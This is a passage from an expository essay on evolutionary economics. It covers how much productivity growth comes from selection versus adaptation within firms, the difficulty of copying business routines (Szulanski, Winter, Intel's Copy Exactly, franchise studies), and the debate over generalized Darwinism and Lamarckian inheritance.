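The link has weakened further in the United States. *Lower responsiveness to change is part of America's productivity problem* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes work by Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and two colleagues. Since 2000, a business's employment growth has responded less to its productivity, while productivity gaps within industries have widened. Among young high-technology firms, the response fell to about half its 1990s peak in manufacturing and two thirds in the economy as a whole. In terms of the equation, $A$ has fallen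 and the variance has risen. Decker and colleagues think expanding and shrinking have become more costly for firms, and estimate that the weaker response has held back productivity considerably.

### Replacement or adaptation

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman expected industries to change mainly through new firms replacing old ones. They developed this view, known as organisational ecology, in articles of 1977 and 1984 and a book of 1989. They argued that customers, employees and courts favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To do both, an organisation has to work in much the same way every day, which also makes it hard to change. Selection therefore favours organisations that resist change, and they called this resistance structural inertia.

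Inertia is strongest in an organisation's core, meaning its purpose, lines of authority, main technology and market. An organisation that changes its core must learn new roles and win trust again, much as a new one does. New organisations often fail, and around half of all new firms close within five years. On this view, trying to adapt may itself hasten failure, so old kinds of organisation mostly disappear and new kinds replace them.

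Organisational ecologists therefore study the rates at which organisations are founded and fail, using long records such as those of American labour unions from the 1830s. Both rates commonly depend on how many organisations of the kind already exist. While there are few, each new one makes the kind more familiar and easier to accept, so foundings rise and failures fall. Once there are many, they compete for the same members, customers and staff, and both trends reverse. These records usually show when an organisation was founded but not which earlier ones it descended from. A new union takes its form from unions in general, so it inherits traits from its kind rather than from a single lineage.

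Biologists have found something similar to a protected core. Schwesinger (2013), in *Natural and Economic Selection*, notes that animals as different as flies and mice share genes that lay out the body from front to back. Mutations in these genes are nearly always harmful, so selection mostly works on changes in how and when the genes are used. Schwesinger adds that models based on replicator equations usually leave out this kind of constraint. They take the differences between members of a population as given and don't include the ways a firm's history limits what it can become.

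The American plant data count against the ecologists' claim as a general rule, because at least half of manufacturing's productivity growth came from plants that stayed open. Even the steel industry, where small scrap-melting mills displaced many of the old integrated works, improved largely because existing plants retooled. Retailing and car repair fit the claim much better. A small shop would have to change its core to join a national chain, whereas a factory can install better machines without changing its purpose or its customers.

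This comparison is not quite fair to the ecologists, however, because decompositions measure productivity, and a plant can become much more productive without changing the features that Hannan and Freeman had in mind. A plant that closes because it tried to change also counts as an exit, so the measured improvement within plants comes only from attempts that the plants survived. A direct test of inertia would compare the failure rates of similar organisations that did and did not change their core.

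### How much of the change is selection?

Estimates vary widely by country. In the studies from several countries that Foster and colleagues compared, improvement within plants made up between 23% and 100% of multifactor productivity growth. In Taiwan the figure was 94% for the average industry but 63% for the median one, so a few industries can change the result substantially. Shifts in share between existing plants made a small or moderate contribution in Canada after 1979, and in one British study they reduced productivity.

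How much selection appears to contribute to productivity growth depends as much on the period measured as on the country. Over a single year, new plants account for about 1% of American manufacturing employment and closing plants for about 2%, so neither can contribute much. Over ten years, the figures are 26% and 28%. Recessions also make selection look more important, because productive plants have idle machines while some less productive ones shrink or close. Improvement within plants contributed about half of multifactor productivity growth around American downturns and about 80% in upturns.

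Two reviews covering 25 countries found small gains from movements of labour between plants. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec, in *Exploring Reallocations' Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, object that the usual method uses a plant's output per worker as a measure of what one more worker would add. Suppose a plant with expensive machines makes 100 units per worker but would gain only 20 from an extra worker, while an older plant makes 50 per worker but would gain 40. Moving a worker from the first plant to the second raises total output by 20, but the usual method counts the move as a loss.

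*The Impact of Plant-Level Resource Reallocations and Technical Progress* uses a different method, based on the value that plants add to final demand. It estimates that reallocation accounted for between 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points of American manufacturing's 2.2% annual productivity growth from 1976 to 1996. This is a good measure of how much an economy gains when labour and materials go where they are worth more, but not of selection, because it can be large even if the plants that grow are less productive than the rest.

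For the fourth test, the between part is the closest measure of the selection effect, and it made up at most a tenth of productivity growth in American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987. Adding all of net entry raises the total to between 18% and 37%, but this overstates selection because new plants also benefited from methods that the whole industry was adopting. Most of the measured improvement over the decade came from changes to existing plants.

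In retailing, the answer depends on whether the population consists of shops or firms. If it consists of shops, nearly all the growth came from new shops replacing old ones. If it consists of firms, part of that growth came from chains closing some of their own shops and opening better ones, which belongs in the transmission effect. The same can happen inside a factory. If a manager tries three ways of arranging the work and keeps the fastest, the census records only that the plant improved, not that the manager chose among variants.

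## How accurately can a business routine be copied to another site?

A good routine can spread through an industry only if people can reproduce it elsewhere. The American retail figures suggest that chains do this well, since their new shops replaced much less productive ones. Yet large performance gaps persist inside firms, even though their units have no patents or trade secrets to keep from one another. When companies compare their own otherwise similar units, the best often performs twice as well as the worst, and Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, mentions gaps of up to ten to one. He called the difficulty of moving knowledge within an organisation internal stickiness, and studied its causes.

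### What makes a practice hard to move

More than 60 companies showed interest in the survey and eight took part in full, among them Chevron, Rank Xerox and the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. Each listed cases in which one unit had adopted a practice from another, such as a procedure for developing software or a method of calculating costs. Szulanski asked only for practices that need many people working together, so that the cases would resemble what Nelson and Winter meant by a routine. For each transfer he sent questionnaires to the unit the practice came from, the unit that received it and a third party. He got back 271, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices.

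He called a transfer sticky if it caused problems that people could not solve in the ordinary way. The questions covered the decision to transfer the practice, its introduction, the effort to make it work well, and the later period when it should have become a habit. They also covered delays, overspending and disappointed expectations. He then looked for the combination of nine possible barriers that best matched the combination of reported difficulties, and the two had a correlation of 0.87. The table gives each barrier's weight in the match, with larger numbers for more important barriers.

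| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the background knowledge to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Nobody is sure exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
| The two units have a distant or laborious relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organisation gives little support to transfers | 0.10 |
| Recipient does not regard the source as reliable | 0.09 |
| The practice has no proven record | 0.09 |
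| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at making new practices stick | −0.25 |

Szulanski concluded that units fail to learn from each other more often because they do not know how to than because they do not want to. Managers usually blame motivation, such as jealousy between divisions or people's rejection of anything they did not invent themselves. Szulanski's conclusion fits the first two barriers well, but the third is less clear, because two units may keep their distance when one of them does not want to cooperate. The unexpected negative weight at the bottom may mean that units that are good at keeping their routines have more old ones to unlearn.

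The survey has some weaknesses. Szulanski asked companies to prefer transfers that had run into difficulty, and abandoned transfers hardly appeared, so the sample lacks both the easiest cases and the complete failures. Only 87 questionnaires were complete enough for the main analysis, though the same three barriers ranked highest when he dropped one measure and could use 142. The same people judged both the barriers and the difficulties, so a manager who had a miserable six months with a new costing system may well have afterwards described the relationship with the other unit as laborious. The survey also measured how much trouble a transfer caused, which is related to the accuracy of the copy but is not the same thing.

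### The template

Some companies, such as McDonald's, are built on opening many similar outlets that sell the same product or service. In *Replication as Strategy*, Winter and Szulanski (2001) call this replication, and they found companies doing it in more than 60 industries. These companies copy from a template, which Winter and Szulanski define as "a relatively successful outlet that could be regarded as the guiding example" (quoted in D'Adderio and Pollock, 2020, *Making Routines the Same*).

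A working shop is a better guide for copying than even a good manual, because nobody knows for certain which features of the shop make it successful. Suppose a successful bakery has a particular recipe, an old oven that runs hot, a talkative assistant and a delivery at five in the morning. The owner can see that the bakery makes money, but she cannot tell which of these features are responsible because they are all present together. Some may matter only in combination. For example, the recipe may work only because the oven runs hot. Some of what the bakers do is also tacit. A manual includes only what somebody thought worth recording, so it may leave out features of the shop that matter.

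A replicator therefore has to explore before it expands, to find out which features it can reproduce elsewhere and which are worth reproducing. Winter and Szulanski call the ideal form of this knowledge the Arrow core, after the economist Kenneth Arrow. No company has all of this knowledge, so a working template remains useful even after the company has written its manual.

The template is also useful when a copy goes wrong. If the second bakery copies everything and still sells less bread, the owner can compare the two bakeries to find the difference. But if the new manager has also changed the recipe, the opening hours and the layout, the owner has no good way of telling which change hurt sales. This is the main reason for Winter and Szulanski's advice, as reported in *Transferring Routines Across Multiple Boundaries*, to get an exact copy of a routine in place before adapting it.

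### How small errors add up

Suppose that the success of a shop depends on twenty linked practices, and that a new team gets each of them right 95 times in 100. The chance that it gets all twenty right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So only about 36 shops in 100 would be complete copies, although the average shop gets 19 practices out of 20 right. How much this matters depends on how the practices are linked. If each practice contributes separately, a shop with 19 correct practices gets about 95% of the benefit. If one wrong practice stops the others from working, nearly two thirds of the new shops will disappoint, and their managers will struggle to explain why.

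Checking a copied routine against a template reduces errors, somewhat as proofreading does when DNA is copied. If inspection catches four out of five mistakes, the error rate for each practice falls from 5% to 1%, and 82 shops in 100 end up with every practice copied correctly.

Accuracy also depends on which shop is copied. If each new shop copied the one that opened before it, and each practice again had a 5% chance of being miscopied each time, only about 60% of the original's practices would survive unchanged after ten rounds. Chains avoid this by training every new owner from the same original, so one shop's errors are not passed on to the next. Where firms imitate whichever rival is nearest, or where employees leave to found firms whose own employees do the same, nothing prevents errors from accumulating.

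Jan Rivkin, a strategy researcher at Harvard Business School, pointed out in 2001 that complexity protects a successful business from imitation but also makes it harder for the owner to open a second site. Rivals who see only the outside of the business will get some of the linked practices wrong, and the owner can make mistakes in copying them too. In his simulations, firms chose among many interacting options, and the original firm saw its own template more clearly than its imitators did, though still imperfectly. Its advantage over them was greatest when the business was moderately complex. The same arithmetic shows why. Suppose that the owner copies each practice correctly 99 times in 100 and a rival 90 times in 100.

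| Linked practices | Owner gets all right | Rival gets all right | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 78% | 7% | 71 |
| 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | 37 |
| 300 | 5% | practically never | 5 |

Anyone can copy a very simple business. Neither rivals nor the owner can copy a very complex one, so it may remain a single excellent site. The routines that spread most within a firm therefore need not be the best ones, because a routine also has to be simple enough for the firm to reproduce and complex enough to keep competitors from copying it and taking the market first.

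### Shops that departed from the standard

Testing whether departures from a template do harm requires data on many copies. In *Reproducing knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues (2007) followed the American outlets of a large franchise chain from 1991 to 2001. In a franchise, independent owners run the shops under contract and pay the chain for its name and methods. This chain sold business services, office supplies and photocopying, mostly to small firms and people working from home. The study, which MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success* describes in more detail, covered nearly 2,500 outlets that opened during the period. Of these, 111 closed, after 3.4 years on average and never after more than seven.

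The chain recommended twelve standard products and the share of sales each should bring in, from 36% for the first to 2% for the last. Owners learned this mix in training. An outlet whose sales were one standard deviation further from this mix was about twice as likely to fail. An outlet whose share of sales from products not on the list was one standard deviation higher was also about twice as likely to fail. Both comparisons allowed for the outlet's size, past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors.

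Their explanation is that a seemingly minor change in products leads to other changes, such as whom the owner hires and how she trains them. An owner who adds a line of greeting cards may disturb something she did not know was important. *Scaling Rapidly While Maintaining Adherence to Operational Routines*, which draws on the team's later work, adds that newcomers tend to underrate the knowledge they receive, because they do not yet know it well, and to overrate their chances of finding something better.

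Outlets may depart from the standard because they are failing, since an owner whose sales are falling may experiment. The researchers also used sales to measure how far each outlet departed from the standard, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that the top product was photocopying and that a cheap copy shop opened across the road. The outlet's photocopying sales would drop, its mix would move away from the recommended one, and it would be more likely to close, even if the owner changed nothing.

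The researchers partly answered the second point. Outlets with an unusual mix also tended to sell products that were not on the list, which suggests that their owners departed from the template on purpose, but not whether they did so out of confidence or desperation. Controlling for past growth and competitors removes some of the difficulty, but a bad location or a weak manager could still produce both the deviation and the failure, so the study does not exclude reverse causation. It also has no cost data, so it cannot show whether some departures made the surviving outlets more profitable.

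*Reproducing knowledge* (2012), the journal version of the study, compares accurate copying with local adaptation, again by which units survive. The estimates above come from the 2007 version. Their best-supported finding is that local changes did not, on the whole, help outlets survive. This is evidence against assuming that directed variation is usually an improvement.

Closures alone can have done little to keep the chain uniform. Fewer than one outlet in twenty closed in the whole period, so even a doubled risk of closure removed few of the outlets that strayed from the routine. If the outlets stayed alike, supervision must have been the main reason.

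### Keeping old copies accurate

Supervising shops takes time, and a growing chain needs the same people to open new ones. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning* examines this conflict in a Fortune 100 franchise chain. It follows all 2,444 American outlets that opened from 1991 to 2000, month by month. The type of business, size and dates match those in the earlier study so closely that it may well be the same chain, in which case the two studies are not independent evidence.

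The chain had 72 area units, each an independent company responsible for one part of the country. Each unit found new franchisees, helped them open, and visited existing outlets to check that they followed the rules. New owners had two weeks of compulsory training, half of it in a working pilot shop. The chain required every outlet to offer the same thirteen products and services, and this list did not change during the period. Owners could also choose from a set of optional products.

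On average, an outlet offered all but one of the thirteen products in a given month, a fidelity of about 92.5% per product. If omissions were independent, only about 36% of outlets would have offered the full list at any one time. The measure is coarse, since an outlet may offer a parcel service but run it badly, so the underlying routines may have been copied less accurately than this.

Outlets left out more of the required products in months when their area unit was opening more new shops. The effect is statistically clear but small. Ten more openings in an area in one month went with one extra missing product for every twenty outlets, and ten is a lot for one month, since the busiest area unit the researchers mention opened 17 shops in a whole year. They got a similar result when they compared only outlets with similar local incomes, populations and competitors.

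They also tried to rule out that something about an area caused both the openings and the omissions. They predicted an area's openings from openings in all other areas that month, and used the prediction in place of the real figure. The estimated effect became about seventeen times larger. This method works only if a national burst of openings affects an outlet's compliance solely through its own area unit, which is doubtful because such a burst may also strain headquarters. The direction of the effect therefore seems well supported, but its size is not.

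The effect was also stronger where an area unit's outlets were further apart, which makes sense if inspectors are short of time. It was weaker in areas where non-compliant outlets had already failed, perhaps because area units had learned from those failures what to look for.

Outlets that lacked at least one required product sold about 5.5% less on average. The direction of cause is uncertain here too. Outlets with higher sales left out fewer products, but outlets whose sales had grown faster over the previous three months left out slightly more, which is some evidence against the simple explanation that struggling owners are the ones who leave products out.

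A fox's DNA stays the same from one year to the next without inspection, but a shop's routines can decay unless someone checks them. A chain that opens shops quickly may be copying its routines into new places while they decay in old ones. In the Price equation, this growth increases the selection effect and makes the transmission effect a little more negative.

### Copying a factory

Computer chip makers face the problem of linked practices in an extreme form, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps and a small disturbance in one can ruin the result of another. Intel responded with a policy it calls "Copy Exactly". According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Intel even uses the same paint on the walls of all its chip plants. Buying the same paint costs almost nothing extra, while testing whether paint affects the chips could take months.

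D'Adderio and Pollock studied an American maker of high-end computers that used Intel's method to try to build the same machine in a new British factory. An earlier transfer that allowed much more flexibility had failed, which lost the company money and damaged its reputation. This time everything had to be the same, including the product, the equipment, the jobs and the training. The two researchers spent three years at the British site and interviewed 36 people or groups of staff from both countries.

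The first difficulty was that there was no single original to copy. British technicians who watched their American colleagues found that one inspected circuit boards for damage before testing them and another did not. On each visit they found parts of the process that nobody had recorded. Staff entered what they saw in a shared database, but the entries lacked the finest details, which the British technicians worked out by experiment. The people involved had little confidence that the copy was accurate.

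They still kept trying to remove the differences. They wrote down the undocumented steps. Where the two sites used different testing software, the British technicians went back to the older American tools, although their own were more advanced. When they could not remove a difference, they recorded it as an exception or put off dealing with it.

Tests at the end of the transfer showed that the British machines performed as well as the American ones. This surprised the company so much that it investigated whether the tests were valid. D'Adderio and Pollock credit the constant repair work. That is plausible, but the result could have a simpler explanation, which is that many of the remaining differences did not affect the machines' performance. The earlier, flexible transfer failed, which suggests that exact copying helped, but this compares only two transfers, and the company had presumably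 learned something from the first.

### When adapting pays

In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski used data on 122 internal transfers and found that adapting a practice made it harder to transfer between countries. They had expected the opposite, and companies that expand abroad are often told to adapt their methods to local conditions. Here again the cause may partly run the other way, since people change a practice when they can't get it to work. But the finding fits the argument about templates, because a unit that changes a practice before mastering it can no longer compare its version with the original.

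Some adaptations are profitable. In the early 1960s Lou Groen ran a McDonald's restaurant in a largely Catholic part of Cincinnati, and he sold very few hamburgers on Fridays, when many Catholics did not eat meat. He asked for permission to sell a fish sandwich. Ray Kroc, who ran the company, preferred his own idea, a slice of pineapple in a bun, and they agreed to sell both on the same Friday. The fish sandwich sold far better, and McDonald's then added it to the menu everywhere.

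Groen's change had several advantages over the average franchisee's. He knew what was wrong and why, so he didn't have to guess which part of the template to change. He left the rest of the restaurant alone, and he could compare his idea with a rival one in the same shop and see within a day whether it had worked. This famous case doesn't show that franchisees usually have good ideas, because people remember the successes, and even Kroc's suggestion failed.

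The cases suggest that exact copying works best when the practices are closely linked, nobody understands the links, and the new site is much like the old one. Chip plants fit this description almost perfectly. Exact copying works less well when a difference in the surroundings is known and affects something that can change without disturbing the rest. Western companies in India, for example, sell shampoo in smaller packets to customers who have less money to spend at once, which doesn't change the factory's mixing routine. The franchise chain's division between thirteen required products and an optional list is a sensible way to apply this distinction.

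Exact copying also preserves the template's faults, a problem that grows with time. The computer maker's industry introduced an entirely new architecture about every four years and large improvements every two, so a perfect copy could soon be out of date. D'Adderio (2014), in *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled*, examines how organisations pursue exact copying and change at the same time when transferring routines.

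A chain can escape part of the dilemma by changing the template itself. Kandora's *Managing Reverse Knowledge Flows in Routine Replication Programs* (2018) lists regular additions from local experience among the factors that affect how well replication works, and cites Anna Jonsson and Nicolai Foss's research on the furniture chain IKEA. With this approach, a change starts in one shop, headquarters tests it, and every shop receives it. The fish sandwich spread this way through existing restaurants, without requiring new ones. Whether that counts as transmission or selection depends on whether the population consists of restaurants or routines.

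## Does economic change follow Darwin's principles or only resemble them?

Nelson and Winter compared routines to genes because the comparison was useful, without claiming that the two work alike. Hodgson and Knudsen go further. In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (2006) they write that "social evolution is Darwinian", and they mean it literally. Their position, generalized Darwinism, has divided evolutionary economists since the early 2000s.

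### The claim

Hodgson and Knudsen start from what they call a complex population system. Its members are similar but not identical. Each needs materials and energy to survive but can reach only some of them at any moment, so it faces scarcity even when the world has plenty. Members wear out and can fail. They can also keep workable solutions and pass some of them on. Amoebas fit this description, and so do firms, as long as they hold together as units and can retain and pass on what works.

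An explanation of how such a system changes has to cover where variety comes from, how useful solutions last and spread, and why some members survive longer or leave more copies than others. These are variation, inheritance and selection, so Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that every adequate explanation will be Darwinian but will always need other details too. For example, selection alone does not explain why some birds have dull feathers and others bright ones. Biologists have to add camouflage in one case and competition for mates in the other, and economists likewise have to supply the details of their own field.

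Critics often object that firms have no DNA. Aldrich and colleagues replied in 2008 that this would matter only if they were drawing an analogy, and that they were proposing a generalization. The Phillips Machine, which models the flow of money through an economy with water in transparent tubes, is an analogy, so every difference between money and water counts against it. The laws of motion are a generalization that covers planets, rockets and billiard balls, and the differences between those objects don't count against it. Biology itself is very varied, since some plants send up new plants from their roots and prions multiply without DNA. Hull, one of the co-authors, thought that principles general enough to cover all of biology would also cover societies.

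The argument is sound as far as it goes, but much of its force comes from the definition, which already includes variation, scarcity and the passing on of solutions. It is therefore no surprise that variation, selection and inheritance follow. Whether industries fit the definition, and whether anyone learns much from saying so, remains open. Aldrich and colleagues accept this. They say critics could succeed by showing that economies are not such systems, that economies can be explained without the three principles, or that applying the principles strictly yields nothing useful. Critics have made all three arguments.

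### Witt's continuity hypothesis

The German economist Ulrich Witt thinks that economic change grew out of biological evolution but has its own causes. Natural selection gave people certain needs and abilities, which still limit what they do. Within those limits, people invent things and learn from one another, and the economy changes as novelties spread. An inherited liking for sweetness may help explain why bakeries sell cakes. But a new cake spreads between bakeries through tasting, copying and advertising, which have no counterpart in genetics.

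Generalized Darwinists accept the first half of this. Stoelhorst (2008), in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*, even treats it as part of their position. Vromen (2008), in *Ontological issues in evolutionary economics*, points out that the two sides ask different questions. Hodgson and Knudsen ask what biological and economic evolution have in common, while Witt asks how biological evolution led to economic evolution, and both could be right.

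The main disagreement is over whether selection is needed to explain how novelty spreads. Witt has proposed describing evolution in general as self-organization, the process by which order, such as the grammar of a language, arises from many interactions without a designer. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that self-organization can explain how an order arises but not why it survives while its rivals disappear, or why it suits its surroundings. They also note that the leading theorists of self-organization in biology, such as Stuart Kauffman, treat it as a complement to natural selection. Change can also come from outside a system, as when the arrival of American warships in Tokyo Bay helped to bring about the overthrow of Japan's feudal order in 1868.

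Stoelhorst gives the best positive reason for bringing in selection. People often explain a feature by its usefulness, which seems to put the effect before the cause, as when they say birds have wings because wings let them fly. Such an explanation works only if the feature has an effect that benefits whoever has the feature, and that benefit keeps the feature in existence. Selection provides this loop. For example, a bakery's mark-up rule brings in profit, which keeps the bakery open and the rule in use.

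But a rule's benefits can keep it in place without selection, as when a baker keeps the rule because she sees that it helps the bakery. Stoelhorst takes his conditions from the philosopher Jon Elster, who also required that the people involved neither intend nor recognise the benefit. Stoelhorst drops those two requirements, so his version also covers practices that last because somebody judges them to be good, which is the kind of cause Witt has in mind.

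### Is an industry a population?

Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, doubt that industries are populations in the sense Darwin's theory requires. Biologists treat a population as a reproductive community. The foxes in a valley form a population because they breed with one another, not because they look alike. Generalized Darwinists instead group firms by shared traits.

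This limits what evolution within the population can explain. If a bakery is by definition a shop that bakes its own bread, one that starts buying in its bread and living off coffee sales leaves the population. Selection among bakeries could then lead to better bakeries but never to a café. The descendants of foxes, by contrast, stay in the same lineage however much they change, which is how new species can arise.

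The objection holds for populations defined by shared traits, but economists could define them by descent instead. Many of the car makers Klepper studied had founders who came from older car makers, so they form lineages of a sort. A lineage could include both a bakery and a café opened by one of its former employees. Biologists have to rely on descent to group bacteria, which multiply by dividing and do not mate. Tracing descent among firms is difficult in practice because many founders come from outside the industry or from several firms, and most records do not show who learned what from whom.

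Scholz and Reydon also complain that generalized Darwinists do not say clearly what they want to explain, beyond "change" in industries. Biologists want to explain why there are so many kinds of organism and why each suits its surroundings. Stoelhorst similarly says that a Darwinian theory explains how things come to fit their environment, how variety arises from common origins, and how complicated adaptations build up. Studying how variety arises from common origins requires knowing the ancestry.

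### What the abstraction leaves out

In *How useful is generalized Darwinism as a framework to study competition* (2006), the economist Guido Buenstorf objects that the copying of routines can be matched to biological inheritance only by ignoring details that matter economically. Phillips's law firms, which tended to suffer when partners left to found new ones, illustrate this. A partner's move can meet the three usual criteria for replication whether or not her old firm suffers, but an economist would want to explain the old firm's loss.

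Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be "Generalized" and of what use would this be?*, deny that variation, inheritance and selection are distinctively Darwinian. Around 1900 Darwin's theory had several rivals. Neo-Lamarckians thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Supporters of orthogenesis thought that variation in each line of descent is constrained to one direction. Saltationists thought that new body plans appear in sudden jumps. These biologists mostly accepted variation, inheritance and some selection, but disagreed about how each worked. Biologists chose between the theories using evidence from genetics and fossils, without help from the abstract principles.

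They conclude that economists should work as biologists did, studying particular processes first and generalizing later. Economists who start from the principles risk noticing only what fits them. Levit and colleagues also find few results. Hodgson and Knudsen's later work pairs interactors with replicators, such as states with laws and families with customs, but pairing states with laws does not explain which laws will spread or why.

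Aldrich and colleagues had already answered that their approach is a framework for explanations, not an explanation itself. They say it is useful because it makes researchers state exactly what varies, what is copied and what selects. It can also suggest hypotheses. For example, new species often arise where a group moves to new surroundings or loses contact with the rest of its species, so new products and industries may tend to arise where institutions are unusual or contact with established producers is weak. Economists can test this hypothesis, though they could also have reached it without Darwin's theory.

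On the evidence so far, the critics have the stronger case in this part of the dispute. Foster and colleagues produced the most informative figures on selection among firms by dividing productivity growth into parts, a method that does not depend on any claim that economies are Darwinian. Vromen argues that Hodgson and Knudsen, under pressure from critics who found too much biology in their scheme, retreated to a version so general that it is almost empty. He thinks Witt's approach does help with theories of consumption and production, but in ways that may owe little to Darwin.

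### Purpose

Nelson agrees with Hodgson and Knudsen on more than the dispute suggests. In an essay on his own brand of evolutionary economics, he calls economic change evolutionary because there is always variety, which some processes winnow and others renew. He says he and his colleagues reached this view mainly by looking at the economy, not by borrowing from biology.

He also sees large differences from biology. Inventors and managers think about what they are doing, often with good knowledge, and both innovation and selection are to a considerable degree deliberate. A firm's survival is only occasionally at stake, because the firm can usually change its practices before it gets into serious trouble. Many firms adopt a new method even when they are under no pressure, because they expect it to be better. Know-how is also partly collective, since what one person learns eventually becomes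 available to others in the same culture.

Hodgson and Knudsen answer that Darwin never assumed that organisms act without thinking, and that he credited even simple animals with a little reason. They also reject the economist John Commons's contrast between natural selection and the "artificial" selection that people carry out. Darwin modeled natural selection on the breeding of animals and plants, and the breeder's aims have causes too. The resulting breeds still have to succeed in the world, as do institutions that people have chosen deliberately.

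This shows that purpose and selection are compatible, but not that selection explains what people do on purpose. When an engineer thickens a beam after calculating the load, her choice is caused by the calculation, and no thinner beam had to fail first. The psychologist Donald Campbell's answer was that foresight is reliable only where it rests on knowledge that people have already tried and tested, so anyone who goes beyond that knowledge is working blind. The engineer's formula does rest on past trials, but it lets her skip thousands of new ones, which is a real difference from mutation.

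Foresight can therefore produce gains that would otherwise come from selection. In the market described earlier, two firms with equal shares had productivities of 10 and 20, and selection raised the average from 15 to 16 in a year. Suppose instead that the weaker firm tests its method before using it, sees how poor it is, and finds one that gives 18. The average now starts at 19 instead of 15. The variance between the firms falls from 25 to 1, so the selection effect in the first year falls from 1.0 to 0.04.

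How the firm found the better method determines whether selection has disappeared in this case or only moved. If its staff tried ten versions, kept the best one and based the next ten on it, then variation, heredity and differential reproduction all occurred inside the firm before the method reached the market. If they worked out the answer in one step, that process did not take place. Most development work probably falls between the two. Purpose also changes which traits do well, because managers who choose what to copy spread the practices they believe work, and they may be wrong.

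### What "Lamarckian" means

Nelson and Winter, and many others, have called economic evolution Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck. The word can mean that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives, that evolution tends towards greater complexity, or that will or purpose drives evolution. The last idea came from Lamarck's hostile critic Georges Cuvier, not from Lamarck. The dispute in economics is mainly about acquired traits.

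*Dismantling Lamarckism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) uses a story to explain what inheriting acquired traits would involve. Social scientists land on "Planet Lamarck", where giraffes stretch for high leaves and necks grow longer with each generation. The visitors report that calves start with the neck length their parents reached. Biologists at home object that a calf with a neck as long as its mother's would not fit in her womb. It would presumably also inherit the harmful traits she had acquired, such as rheumatism and failing eyesight.

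So the calf can inherit only a tendency to grow a long neck. Biologists call the inherited instructions the genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop from them the phenotype. According to Hodgson and Knudsen, inheritance is Lamarckian if the parent's stretched neck alters the parent's own instructions to favour long necks more strongly, and the parent passes on the altered instructions. Anyone who ignores the genotype cannot tell inheritance from contagion. A calf can catch a virus from its mother, but biologists would not say that it inherited the virus in this sense.

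They think Lamarckian inheritance is unlikely in nature. Something would have to identify the instructions responsible for a long neck and change only those, even though genes and traits do not match one to one. Something would also have to keep injuries from being passed on. They argue that only selection could do this, so Lamarckian inheritance would still depend on Darwin's principle. They add that an organism that rewrote its instructions too readily could lose what its ancestors had learned in other environments.

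Hodgson and Knudsen's argument about societies builds on one of Hull's. Ideas correspond to genes rather than bodies, so someone who picks up an idea and passes it on has not passed on an acquired trait in Lamarck's sense. The same reasoning applies to routines. If a firm's routines are its genotype, then a firm that improves a routine and copies it to a new branch has altered its genotype and reproduced it. This looks more like a deliberate mutation than the inheritance of an acquired trait. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that the Lamarckian label does not transfer easily to economic change, though they accept that firms can alter their own routines.

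The conclusion depends on where one draws the line between instructions and results. In Feldman and Pentland's account, a routine's abstract pattern could count as the genotype and each performance as the phenotype. When one manager's decision to skip the second interview becomes the company's usual practice, a performance has changed the pattern. If a new office then hires the same way, it has inherited the change, which seems to meet Hodgson and Knudsen's own conditions.

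Their reasons for doubt are also weaker for firms than for giraffes, because people can watch what was done and amend the rule, a step that is very difficult in nature. People do this imperfectly. In Szulanski's survey, uncertainty about why a practice works was one of the main barriers to transferring it. A manager who opens a second bakery will not copy the first one's cracked oven, so judgement can filter out damage without any bakery having to close, though it misses faults that nobody has noticed.

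Some economic inheritance therefore looks Lamarckian in the strict sense, and Hodgson and Knudsen do not rule this out. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, a page on his website, Hodgson objects to a writer who reported that the pair consider cultural evolution "strictly non-Lamarckian". But they firmly deny that Lamarck offers an alternative to Darwin, and they seem to be right, since Darwin believed that some acquired traits are inherited.

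### Facts and words

Some of the disagreements would survive even a complete record of an industry, with every routine, who learned it from whom, and what became of each firm. Witt and Hodgson could agree on every entry and still differ over whether to call the process Darwinian. The same is true of "Lamarckian" and, to a large extent, of the choice between analogy and generalization. Hodgson and Knudsen would object that their generalization is a claim about the world, and it is, in so far as it says that industries have variation, inheritance and selection. But once everybody agrees on how much of each there is, the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe the process.

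The record would settle other disagreements, and less complete evidence could go some way towards settling them now.

| Question of fact | Evidence that would help to decide it |
|---|---|
| Do new firms inherit routines from particular older ones? | Whether they resemble their founders' former employers more than unrelated firms of the same age and place, allowing for the founders' ability |
| Does more change come from selection or from alteration? | The same split of the total, applied to firms, plants and routines in one industry |
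| Do practices spread because their users prosper, or because managers expect them to work? | Dates of adoption, compared with the dates when earlier users' results became known |
| How well can innovators foresee success? | Forecasts from before launch, including those for projects that firms cancelled |
| Do Darwinian principles lead to findings that other approaches miss? | Predictions from each approach, published before the data come in |

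There is some evidence on two of these. Shifts of market share played a small part in American manufacturing, which favours Witt and Nelson, although trials inside plants may hide some selection. Franchise owners' departures from the standard products did not, on the whole, help their outlets survive. This suggests that ordinary managers have limited foresight, which is closer to Campbell's view.

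The two sides' positions on terminology changed little in later papers. *Understanding Organizational Evolution* (Hodgson, 2013) argues that researchers are mistaken to call Hannan and Freeman's stress on selection "Darwinian" and the opposing stress on adaptation "Lamarckian", as if one excluded the other. It also maintains that no other general framework for such systems is viable. Scholz and Reydon, replying in the same journal, left open whether evolution in the strict sense occurs outside biology, calling this an empirical matter and putting the burden of proof on those who say it does. By 2024 Hodgson was writing about another label, "Social Darwinism". He argued that no group ever called itself by that name, that critics almost always applied it to their opponents, and that its use as a term of abuse has cut short discussion of whether ideas from biology help to explain economic change.

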